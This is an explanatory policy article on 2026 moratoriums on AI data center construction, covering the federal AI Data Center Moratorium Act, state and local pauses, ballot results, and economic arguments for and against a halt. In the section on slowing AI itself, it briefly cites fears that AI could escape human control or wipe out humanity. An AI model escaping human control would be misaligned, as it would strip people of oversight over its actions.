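# What a pause in AI data center construction could protect: the arguments and the evidence

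## What a construction pause is and where one has been tried

A pause in AI data center construction is a temporary government halt on approving, building or connecting the large computing sites used to train and run AI. The legal act that imposes it is called a moratorium. Supporters want time to protect household electricity bills, reliable power, water supplies and the towns where data centers are built. Some also want to slow AI itself so that safety research and regulation can catch up. Ireland, Amsterdam and Singapore tried pauses some years ago. In 2026 the idea spread through the United States. New York, Texas and Oregon each halted some part of the process, and members of Congress introduced a bill to stop construction nationwide.

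### What a data center needs, and how much is coming

A data center is a building or campus full of servers, the computers that deliver online services around the clock. An AI data center exists mainly to train AI models or run them for users. Its servers hold specialized chips and sit in tall metal cabinets called racks. Nearly all the electricity this equipment uses turns into heat, according to Scientific American's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*. Removing that heat with fans, pumps, chillers and cooling towers takes more electricity and, in some designs, evaporates a lot of water. Most sites draw power from the grid and keep diesel generators for outages. A developer therefore needs land, local building approval, environmental permits and a grid connection as well as chips, and a government can hold up a project at any of those points.

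Engineers measure a data center's size by the power it can draw. A 50-megawatt (MW) site can use as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. "Hyperscale", the industry's word for the largest class, typically means more than 100 MW, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

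The apparent size of the build-out depends heavily on which projects one counts. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), applicants in Texas had asked for 474 GW of new power by August 2026, about 90 percent of it for data centers. The data center share is roughly 427 GW, equal to the output of more than 400 large nuclear reactors. This figure reflects what developers hope to build rather than what is under construction, because a request costs far less than a building and one developer can file similar requests in several places.

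The amount of demand a freeze would delay is much smaller if only projects near completion are counted. Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reported an estimate by the research firm BNEF that a state freeze on connections could delay 49.8 GW of data center demand. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT (2026), counted 17 large data centers and cryptocurrency sites that the freeze would affect by the end of 2026 and that needed only its final permission to switch on. Their combined peak demand, spread over five years, was 6.6 GW. In New York, data centers accounted for nearly 12 GW of connection requests in May 2026, more than 8 GW of which had joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Queues are a poor guide to what will exist in five years, but detailed figures for what individual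 sites use today are also often missing or inconsistent.

A large data center usually takes 18 to 36 months to build, while new grid infrastructure, such as transmission lines, usually takes five to ten years. A one-year pause is a third to two-thirds of the time it takes to build a data center, but only a tenth to a fifth of the time a utility needs to expand the grid.

### What a pause can stop

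Most pauses stop new permits. They block developers who have a plan and perhaps a site but no approval, while developers who already have approval can still build. A freeze on grid connections takes effect later in a project and can leave a finished building without power, although in principle an owner who generates electricity on site could go ahead. A pause can also halt construction already under way, or ban upgrades at operating data centers, where an owner can add a great deal of computing power by replacing old chips with new ones, without any new construction.

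These categories can overlap, because a half-built project often needs further permits. An earlier New York proposal, Senate Bill S.9144, would have paused state and local permits for at least three years for data centers of 20 MW or more. It would have left existing permits alone but blocked new ones for sites already under construction, according to DLA Piper's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits*, so a builder who still needed a permit would have had to stop.

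### The federal bill

The broadest proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a 2026 bill that would halt construction and upgrades nationwide. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a House version with nine cosponsors on June 24, 2026 (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill has not become law, and supporters will have to reintroduce it after the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

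A site can meet the bill's definition of an AI data center in two ways. First, any site that develops or operates AI models "at scale" qualifies, whatever its power demand, but the bill does not define "at scale". Second, a site qualifies if its maximum power exceeds 20 MW and it has equipment either to deliver at least 20 kilowatts (kW) to a single rack or to cool its hardware with liquid. A thousand racks at 20 kW each would draw 20 MW before any cooling. The second test applies regardless of what the computers do, so a large liquid-cooled center for scientific computing or video could also qualify. Connected or neighboring buildings under common control count as one site, so a developer can't avoid the definition by splitting a campus into small pieces.

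Under the bill, construction or upgrading "may not commence or proceed". This would stop new groundbreakings. It would also stop work at half-built sites, which makes the bill much stricter than a typical permit pause. The ban on upgrades may matter just as much. Because the definition covers equipment such as server racks as well as buildings, a plain reading would prevent the owner of a finished data center from installing newer, more powerful racks. But the bill doesn't define "upgrading", so the scope of the ban is uncertain, and a court might well allow repairs or like-for-like replacement. Existing data centers could keep running.

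The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more further laws that expressly ended it and that met a long list of conditions:

- Federal officials would have to review AI products and approve them before release, checking that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers would have to share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, through policies to prevent job losses and to spread the companies' wealth.
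- New or upgraded data centers could not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive government subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities would get the power to approve or reject them.

Some of these conditions, read literally, are nearly impossible to guarantee, since almost any large building does some environmental harm. But Congress would judge its own compliance, and a later Congress could repeal the act, so the conditions would be more of a political commitment than a legal constraint. Only some of them concern the data centers themselves. The rest would regulate AI products and the economy around them, which shows how much the sponsors want from a pause.

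In the meantime, the Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each site's water and energy use, emissions, noise, jobs and finances, and would have the power to conduct inspections and issue subpoenas. The bill would also place restrictions on exporting AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

### The states

No state has gone as far as the federal bill would. The table gives the position in the first week of December 2026.

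| Measure | What it stops | Projects covered | Duration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York executive order | Certain state environmental permits | 50 MW or more | Until the state completes a review | In force |
| New York legislation | New permits | 20 MW or more | One year | Passed, awaiting the governor |
| Maine legislation | New facilities | Over 20 MW | 18 months | Vetoed |
| Texas directive | Final approval to draw grid power | 75 MW or more, as ERCOT applies it | Until an audit ends | In force under ERCOT's schedule |
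| Oregon land order | Unapproved requests to use state property | Data center projects | To July 1, 2027, unless the state acts sooner | In force |

New York was the first state to impose a statewide moratorium. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing certain permits for building or expanding large data centers, unless the department had already judged an application complete. Local governments can still issue their own permits, and sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finalizes its study of how data centers affect energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. The governor's office said the pause would last up to one year, but the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) pointed out that the order sets no deadline for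 the study, so the pause could run longer.

The legislature had already passed its own bill on June 4. The bill's 20 MW threshold would cover mid-sized projects that the governor's order does not, and the bill would add lasting rules on energy efficiency, labor and electricity rates, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). The order is stricter in one respect, because it lacks the bill's exemption for projects that have started construction by the bill's effective date. The order could therefore block a developer who has broken ground but still lacks a complete application for a state permit. Hochul had until December to approve the legislation, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction*. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill was still on its way to the governor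 on December 2.

Maine nearly adopted a pause first. Its legislature approved an 18-month pause while a council studied electricity prices, the grid and the environment, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026, and the veto stood. Mills supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed one that exempted a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that Maine did end its tax incentives for data centers and set up an advisory council, and that lawmakers in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centers.

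On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit that froze new grid connections for data centers in Texas. The state's utility regulator and ERCOT must verify every project seeking a connection before letting any more proceed. The audit covers water sources, cooling technology, public subsidies, ownership and reliance on the grid, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. The freeze does not affect data centers already in operation.

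The freeze is narrower than Abbott's announcement suggested. It applies only to data centers and cryptocurrency sites of 75 MW or more, which ERCOT has stopped giving permission to switch on. Sites between 25 and 75 MW can still connect, and an April count found 157 of them, with a combined demand of about 8.8 GW. The regulator also let ERCOT keep processing large projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The checks are meant to weed out projects that may never happen. Depending on how they entered the queue, developers must show that they control the site, have a binding construction contract, have a confirmed customer and have arranged for equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive. Those who fail or do not answer lose their place in the current round of grid studies. On the schedule from August, ERCOT files its reports on December 10 and the regulator meets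 on December 17.

Oregon has built up a pause through separate measures because its governor cannot impose one outright. State law already bars new data centers from one property-tax break until 90 days after the 2027 legislative session ends, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026). In the summer, Governor Tina Kotek ended the use of state land for a data center in Salem and endorsed local moratoriums. She acknowledged in a statement from the Oregon Governor's Office that the state lacked the authority for a statewide moratorium. On September 8, Kotek told every state agency to stop work on unapproved requests for leases, rights-of-way, land-use permits and sales of state property for data centers. She later asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits too, which Data Center Dynamics' *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek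 asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* described as a de facto moratorium. Kotek wants the legislature to pass a formal moratorium in 2027, according to Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026).

### Counties, cities and the November ballots

Most restrictions are local. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. The Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a count by the news site Heatmap of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centers. That total includes outright bans and permanent rules as well as temporary pauses, so it overstates the number of moratoriums.

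In a typical local moratorium, a council or county board stops taking applications for data centers for some months while its staff write rules for them, then starts again. Hillsboro, the center of Oregon's chip industry, adopted the state's first in late July, a 120-day halt to new land-use applications (OPB, 2026). It would have expired in late November unless the city extended it. A Maryland county chose two years. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centers, voted to pause new applications, according to Data Center Dynamics. A local halt doesn't affect the data centers a county already has, and it may either prevent new ones or send them to neighboring areas.

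On November 3, 2026, voters decided local measures that would restrict data center construction in various ways, and opponents of data centers won almost all of them. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. Other published counts put the total at 42, and some omit the industry's one victory, which *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) places in Harwood, North Dakota. That omission probably does not explain the different totals, because a count of 41 in which data centers lost "nearly" every time must already include an exception. Perhaps the counters disagreed about whether a borderline question was about data centers. Opponents won almost all the measures on either count, but towns that put such a question on the ballot are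 likely to be towns where opposition was already strong.

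## The case for a pause

Supporters of a pause make two main arguments. Ratepayer, environmental and community groups object to how data centers affect the surrounding areas and power grids, while people who fear advanced AI are concerned about what the computers inside make possible. Many supporters hold both views, and Sanders argues for both, but the arguments rest on different premises, and a pause would have to achieve different things for each.

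Local opponents of data centers have different reasons for objecting. By June 2026, more than 800 groups in 49 states were working to stop about 1,500 planned data centers, according to Spotlight PA (2026), a Pennsylvania news organization, which described these efforts as a series of distinct fights. At a single hearing, one resident may object to light pollution, another to greenhouse gases and a third to AI itself.

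### Construction ahead of the rules

The environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium in October 2025 and organized a letter to Congress that December. More than 230 organizations signed, from Greenpeace and Physicians for Social Responsibility to small local groups. In the letter, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), they asked for a halt to the approval and construction of all new data centers "until adequate regulations can be enacted". The argument that they and their allies make runs roughly as follows:

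1. Developers are building data centers faster than governments can write rules for them.
2. Much of the cost falls on people who never agreed to bear it, through electricity bills, water supplies and pollution.
3. The power plants and pipelines that serve data centers last for decades, so officials cannot easily undo a mistake.
4. Governments should therefore stop new construction until the rules are ready.

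If the country's data centers tripled in five years, the signers wrote, they would use as much electricity as about 30 million households and, for cooling alone, as much water as 18.5 million households. The signers also said that data centers had largely driven a 21.3 percent rise in electricity rates between 2021 and 2024, but they gave no breakdown of the data centers' share. The letter was mainly about the environment, but its list of harms ended with the jobs that AI might eliminate, which is an objection to AI itself.

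According to Ruddock (2025) in *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, secrecy is one reason the rules lag. In The Dalles, Oregon, a newspaper asked how much water Google's data centers used. City officials, who had signed a nondisclosure agreement with Google, sued to keep the figure private. Near Tucson, Arizona, county officials held secret talks with a project's developers for more than a year, and residents heard about the plan only weeks before the vote to rezone the land. These cases support the second premise as well as the first, because people cannot agree to a burden they haven't been told about.

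A disclosure rule would deal with the secrecy without stopping construction. Ruddock accepts that rules on energy, water, utility rates and air pollution can block the same projects, and sees a moratorium mainly as a way to give a town time to write them. Julie Bolthouse, who works on land use for an environmental group in northern Virginia, said "the goal is to slow down." She told Ruddock that the local utility had contracted to serve 47 GW of demand on a grid whose peak was 23 GW.

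The third premise, about decisions that are hard to undo, best explains why these groups want a halt now rather than better rules later. In June 2026, Paco Fabián of Our Revolution, a progressive campaign group, warned that new projects could "lock us into decades of higher costs". That month, Food & Water Watch sent Congress a second letter and helped start a national coalition. The signers had grown to more than 520 organizations in 48 states, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The demand had narrowed from all new data centers to hyperscale ones.

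An essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, adds that nobody knows how much electricity AI will need. It cites an estimate that utilities receive five to ten times as many connection requests as there will be data centers. If a utility builds gas plants for demand that never arrives, its other customers may have to pay for them. But this uncertainty also weakens the case for a pause, because blocking data centers that nobody was going to build prevents no harm.

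### Why towns may not be able to act alone

A local moratorium may not protect the town that adopts it. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, gives two reasons in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. A data center that connects to the grid in one town can raise bills for every customer in the utility's region, and a developer who meets resistance can move to a neighboring district with weaker protections. The institute cites a project that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line into Mississippi, where it affected people who share the same air and water.

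The institute calls this a collective action problem, meaning that each town has a reason to do something that leaves the towns worse off as a group. Suppose a data center would add $4 million a year to electricity bills in each of two neighboring towns and pay $5 million a year in taxes to the town that hosts it. The host would gain $1 million a year, while a town that refused and saw the project go next door would lose $4 million. Each town therefore has a reason to accept the project, even though together they would lose $3 million a year. They would avoid that loss if neither could accept the project.

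A statewide pause solves the problem between towns in the same state, but many grids cross state lines, so states can face the same problem with each other. The institute therefore wants Congress to act. It cites the Sanders bill as a strong example, but its own proposal is more modest. The national pause would last a limited time, during which states, towns and utility regulators would write their own rules. Federal law would not override stricter local rules.

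This argument applies only to harms that cross town lines. A town worried about noise or truck traffic can protect itself with its own moratorium, and a national pause would also apply to towns that want a data center and would bear most of the harm themselves. There are also ways to resolve the dilemma without a halt. In the example above, a rule that made the data center repay the $8 million it added to bills would remove the conflict between the towns. But Congress or the states would first have to agree on such a rule, and supporters of a pause doubt they will while construction is moving so fast.

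Supporters disagree about what should happen when a pause ends. For local pauses, the AI Now Institute's *Moratoriums* recommends at least 180 days, enough to notify residents and hear from them, and notes that the process can end in a ban. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those larger than 12,500. Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch said, after the Sanders bill appeared, that it was still an open question "if – not how" the industry could operate without unacceptable harm. For people who share Jones's doubt, a pause is a chance to decide whether to have large data centers at all.

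### Slowing AI itself

According to Mother Jones (2026), Sanders became the first national politician to call for a moratorium in December 2025, days after the first letter. In February 2026 he said that local officials were right about land, water and electricity costs, but that these were "not the only reasons" for a pause. He also cited mass unemployment and the possibility that AI could escape human control (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*). On March 25, he and Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill whose stated purpose was to slow AI development and "give democracy a chance to catch up" (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

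Written out in full, this second argument has more steps than the first:

1. AI is advancing fast enough to eliminate millions of jobs, and it may become smarter than people and escape their control.
2. The government is not ready to deal with either danger.
3. More capable AI depends on more compute, and more compute depends on more data centers.
4. A data center is a large, visible object that the law can stop.
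5. Halting construction would therefore slow AI and give the government time to prepare.

Sanders drew the bill's findings, the opening section in which Congress would state its reasons, almost entirely from the words and plans of technology leaders and researchers. He quotes Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, comparing AI to "summoning the demon". He also cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent.

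The quotations show that people who know the technology well take these dangers seriously, but they are weaker evidence of how likely the dangers are. Executives who sell AI have a financial reason to describe it as world-changing, and Hinton's range is a personal judgment rather than a calculation. However, Hinton has no AI company to promote, and companies don't usually promote a product by warning that it might kill its customers.

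Other findings concern calls for restraint. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused. Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down, again if other countries did. A 2023 open letter with more than 1,000 signers called for companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, and for governments to step in if they refused. None of these statements calls for a halt to construction. Hassabis and Amodei also made their support conditional on other countries doing the same, while the bill would begin the halt in the United States whatever other countries did.

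On the second premise, Sanders told reporters that Congress was "totally unprepared for the magnitude of the changes" under way, according to Noor. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, an article for the Wall Street Journal, Sanders attributes this partly to the industry's money, writing that AI companies had spent more than $185 million to keep the government from acting. But an unprepared Congress under heavy lobbying might also struggle to pass the moratorium, or the laws that would end it.

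The case for a pause depends heavily on the third premise, but the bill's findings never mention it. Developers train an AI model by running an enormous calculation on thousands of chips, and larger calculations have generally produced more capable models. Researchers also need chips to test new methods, so a shortage could slow the discovery of better ones. But companies can get more out of the chips they already have, and forecasters disagree about how much delay a halt would cause.

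Construction is an attractive target mainly because it is easy to see. A company can change how it trains a model without telling anyone, but it cannot hide a campus that draws as much power as a city. Inspectors can apply the bill's 20 MW test by measuring a site's power supply and looking at its cooling system, without judging how intelligent the software is. A building is also easier to organize against. According to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, advocates of AI safety are few and need allies, and grassroots opposition to local data centers has proved much easier to build.

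People inside the AI companies have since moved toward supporting a slowdown, though not a construction ban. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged Washington to back an international system that could slow AI development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. The two towns above are in much the same position, except that the companies' race crosses national borders, and Congress has no power to stop it abroad.

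Sanders has also targeted AI development directly. In September he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill has not moved since it went to a Senate committee that month, but Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). It targets the feared technology much more precisely than a construction halt does, but it would be harder to enforce because officials would have to find out what companies were doing inside their data centers.

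### The value of waiting

Both camps argue for acting before the harms are certain. Wenonah Hauter, who leads Food & Water Watch, wanted a halt in order to examine possible harms "before it's too late" (*230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers*, 2025). Sanders acknowledged in a Senate speech in early December 2026 that experts' fears about AI might prove misplaced, but added, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026).

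Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." Waiting has this value when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is on the way.

Suppose a state is deciding whether to allow a data center and a gas plant to power it. The project has a 60 percent chance of bringing the state a net benefit of $100 million and a 40 percent chance of causing a net loss of $120 million. Allowing it now is worth $12 million on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120), so a state that had to decide today should say yes.

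Now suppose the state can wait a year, at a cost of $20 million in lost taxes and delayed services, and that a study will show which outcome to expect. The state then allows the project only if the expected outcome is good. Waiting is worth 0.6 × $100 million − $20 million, or $40 million. That is $28 million more than building at once, even though building at once also has a positive expected value.

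That result depends on the assumptions, as the table shows. All amounts are averages in millions of dollars.

| Assumption | Build now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study settles the question | 12 | 40 | Wait |
| The study has an even chance of settling it | 12 | 16 | Wait, narrowly |
| The year teaches the state nothing | 12 | −8 | Build now |
| The study settles it, but the state could repair a bad project later, leaving a loss of only 30 | 48 | 40 | Build now |

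The first row follows a simple rule. If *p* is the chance of a bad outcome, *L* the loss it would bring and *C* the cost of waiting, then waiting a year to settle the question is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Here 0.4 × 120 is 48, so the state should wait if the delay costs less than $48 million. The rule assumes that the good project will still be available a year later. If the developer would leave permanently, the state would have to add the lost benefit to *C*.

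The last two rows of the table are the main concern for the local case. Regulators can sometimes change what a data center pays for electricity after it opens, so some of the harm to bills may be reversible, but a gas plant is harder to undo. A pause also has to produce something. New York tied its pause to a study, and Texas tied its freeze to an audit. The 230 groups that signed the letter asked Congress to wait for regulations, so the value of their pause depends on how likely lawmakers are to pass good ones in that time.

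When the same arithmetic is applied to advanced AI, only the part of the risk that a pause removes should count. Otherwise, even a small chance of human extinction would seem to justify almost any delay, because the possible loss is so large. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 1,000,000 on some scale and a pause as a loss of 500. The pause is worth having if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.05 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but a pause could also raise the chance, perhaps by giving less careful developers the lead, and an increase of that size would do as much harm as the reduction would do good. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is an estimate of the danger, not of how much a construction pause would change it. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports efforts to restrain AI but warns that the downsides of the options actually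 available can sometimes outweigh their benefits.

### Where the two cases part

A moratorium might block a large data center in a dry county with a strained grid. If the company built it there two years later, under rules that made it pay for its own clean power and use recycled water, the residents would have most of what they wanted. They might be equally content if the company built in a cooler region with spare electricity instead. Climate groups would care how the other site got its power, since greenhouse gases do the same damage wherever they are emitted, but they too could accept a data center that ran on new clean energy.

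Those outcomes achieve little for someone who fears advanced AI. After the move to another region, the same chips still run the same models. The two-year delay helps only if the company does not add chips elsewhere to make up for it. The second case for a pause depends on slowing the growth of the world's total AI compute, or at least of the compute available to the most advanced developers. On this view, reducing a data center's pollution, noise and effect on bills would not make it less dangerous.

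This difference helps explain two of the more unusual parts of the federal bill. An export ban on chips would not lower electricity bills in Virginia, but it matters to people who want to limit compute, because American chips that could not go into new American data centers might otherwise go abroad. The ban on upgrades serves both cases, because new equipment can draw more power as well as add compute, but it matters most to people who want to limit compute.

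The sponsors have described their aim in different ways. In March, Sanders's office said that the pause should last until safeguards protected, among other things, "the future of humanity". When the House version appeared in June, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office replaced that phrase in its summary with "long-term economic and social stability", although she still spoke of the "existential harm" that AI posed to society. Sanders, by contrast, has moved towards emphasizing existential risk. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, reported that he was preparing to make it the next political fight over AI.

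The two camps are allied partly for convenience. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that a data center moratorium is not good policy but that parts of one would be tolerable if it strengthened the political bloc against AI. Masley, a blogger who is very worried about advanced AI, doubts that the backlash against data centers will do much for safety on its own and sees its main value as a chance to get more people thinking seriously about AI. People worried about AI also risk losing many of their allies while compute keeps growing, because developers could meet many of the local demands by paying for their own power and water systems.

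## The case against a pause

Opponents of a pause disagree with each other about as much as its supporters do. Some accept most of the local complaints but want permanent rules instead. Others want the country to build faster. Some critics on the left want public control of AI and doubt that stopping construction will bring it. Still others fear advanced AI as much as Sanders does but expect a construction halt to make the technology harder to limit. Evidence against one of these views may not weaken the others. Proof that data centers raise electricity bills, for example, would strengthen the case for better rules as much as the case for a halt.

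### Rules instead of a halt

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) treats the public's worries about electricity rates, water and the environment as genuine, but objects that a moratorium does nothing about projects already under way, which will run for years. People who live near those sites need audits, public reporting and agreements that commit developers to specific community benefits. They also need legal protection from higher electricity bills, because some companies have so far only pledged to cover their own costs. Disclosure matters most at the start, because estimates of the harm vary widely and analysts can't get the companies' data.

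Brookings would accept a moratorium if officials used the time to gather data, publish it and negotiate with companies and residents. New York's pause, during which a state agency must identify possible new rules for data centers, meets part of that condition, and many local moratoriums aim to. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that more than 300 local moratoriums were in force across 45 states in early November, often adopted to give officials time to write zoning, water and energy rules. On this view, the dispute with moderate supporters of a pause is narrow, because both sides want rules and differ over whether construction must stop while officials write them.

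*The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026) goes further and makes a free-market case against a pause. Depp concedes that residents have reason to complain about noise, secrecy and tax breaks, and opposes the tax breaks too. But Depp argues that costs should be charged to whoever causes them. A data center should pay for the grid equipment it needs, post a deposit that it forfeits if it reserves power and never builds, and pay a price for water that reflects local scarcity. Depp objects that a pause would not collect any of this money or get power plants built.

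Depp's deeper argument is that officials can't know in advance which response to expensive power or a slow grid connection is cheapest at each site. A developer can use less power, shift some computing to off-peak hours, bring its own supply, move or give up. A price lets every developer work out which option is cheapest, while a halt prevents them from doing so.

Texas is Depp's main example. Only 28 of 377 companies answered a state survey about their plans, so regulators were trying to protect the grid from projects that might not exist. Deposits and deadlines would expose the doubtful ones. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), offers some support, citing industry insiders who say that two-thirds of data center power requests "vanish" when developers have to pay. However, the Texas freeze is itself a way of sorting real projects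 from speculative ones. The state could have run the same checks without delaying the real projects, but a company that ignores a survey is more likely to answer an audit if it can't get electricity until it does.

Depp also wants rules that apply to harms rather than industries. A 450 MW chemical plant and a 450 MW data center may strain the grid equally, so a rule about grid strain should cover both. This is a good objection to a pause meant only to protect the grid, but it doesn't answer people who object to AI itself, because chemical plants don't train AI models.

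Pricing has limits even for local harms. Regulators have to decide how to divide the cost of shared equipment, and if they divide it wrongly, households pay. Depp acknowledges that utilities have reasons to overbuild or to shift risk onto customers who can't leave. Electricity rates also don't cover the risk that AI escapes human control.

### What a year's delay costs

A different group of opponents thinks the United States should build more, and sooner. In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Koopman and Frazier argue that computing is the foundation of AI, so pausing computing means pausing AI. They say a halt would only ration "progress through politics", without gaining time for safety.

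Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more concerned with security. They want democracies to stay ahead of China and other authoritarian states, partly because they think a clear lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. They want a larger share of AI construction to happen in democracies, not more construction worldwide. Congress has moved somewhat toward this camp. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed a law that speeds up federal permits for infrastructure. Hunter notes, however, that data centers typically don't need federal permits, so states and towns make most of the decisions.

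The best figure for the cost of delay comes from a financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues built for a hypothetical 100 MW data center. They estimate revenue by assuming that an hour on one of its chips initially sells for $10, that customers use the chips 70 percent of the time, and that prices fall as newer chips appear. They then subtract the cost of the building, power, staff and taxes, and of new chips every four years. The model covers twelve years and adds an estimate of what the business would be worth afterward. They discount future money by about 6 percent a year, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today.

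The estimate for a typical American site is roughly $10 billion. Opening the site a year late lowers that estimate by about $550 million, or 5.5 percent. The table compares this with the other changes tested.

| Change | Loss to the owner of a 100 MW US site |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
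| Three-month delay | About $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Nearly all of the $550 million comes from discounting. At a 6 percent discount rate, profits worth $10 billion today would be worth $10 billion ÷ 1.06, or $9.43 billion, if they all arrived a year later, a loss of about $570 million. The loss is much smaller than a year of revenue, which would be about $2.4 billion at the paper's rate of nearly $200 million a month, because in the model the profits are delayed rather than lost.

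The $550 million estimate assumes that a large technology company pays for the building with its own cash, so it leaves out the interest a borrower would owe on a half-finished site and the risk that the financing would collapse. It also leaves out the advantage an AI company gains by training a better model before its rivals do. These omissions make the estimate too low for some projects, but it could be too high for others. The revenue estimates are much less certain than the costs, and an owner forced to wait through a fall in demand for AI might benefit from the delay. The figure also excludes any damage to neighbors that the delay prevents.

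Above all, the $550 million is a loss to one owner, not to the country. At that rate, delaying a gigawatt of capacity for a year would cost its owners about $5.5 billion. But a pause that delayed many projects at once would also make computing scarcer. AI users would pay more or get less, while owners of existing data centers could charge higher prices. Depp counts the users' loss among the "unseen" costs of a halt, along with the inventions that scarce computing delays. Neither Depp nor Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how large the users' loss would be.

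The gain to owners of existing data centers could be large. In the Carnegie model, 5 percent more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 percent, or roughly $850 million, which is more than a blocked competitor loses from a year's delay. The gain from a short pause would be smaller, because prices would be higher for only part of the site's life. Still, the result supports Depp's warning that a measure meant to restrain the biggest technology companies could protect them from competition. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. The federal bill's ban on upgrades would stop such companies from adding equipment, but they could still charge more for the computing power they already have.

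### The objection from the left

Holly Jean Buck, who teaches environment and sustainability at the University at Buffalo, is at the opposite end of politics but fears a similar result. In the Jacobin article *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, Buck calls a moratorium "a terrible idea" that would probably worsen the concentration of wealth its supporters want to stop. Buck also expects it to push the burdens onto places with weaker governments and fewer environmental safeguards.

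In *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, Buck proposes a public jobs program for displaced workers and regulation of AI on the model of electricity or water companies. Regulators typically set what these companies may charge and require them to serve everyone in their area. Similar powers over AI would apply to existing data centers, whereas a moratorium on construction gives the public no say in how owners use them.

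The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders welcome the local campaigns in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), but think the focus on buildings obscures the wealth and political influence of AI companies. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) suggests taxing AI computation. Such a tax would apply to every chip in use, including those installed before any pause.

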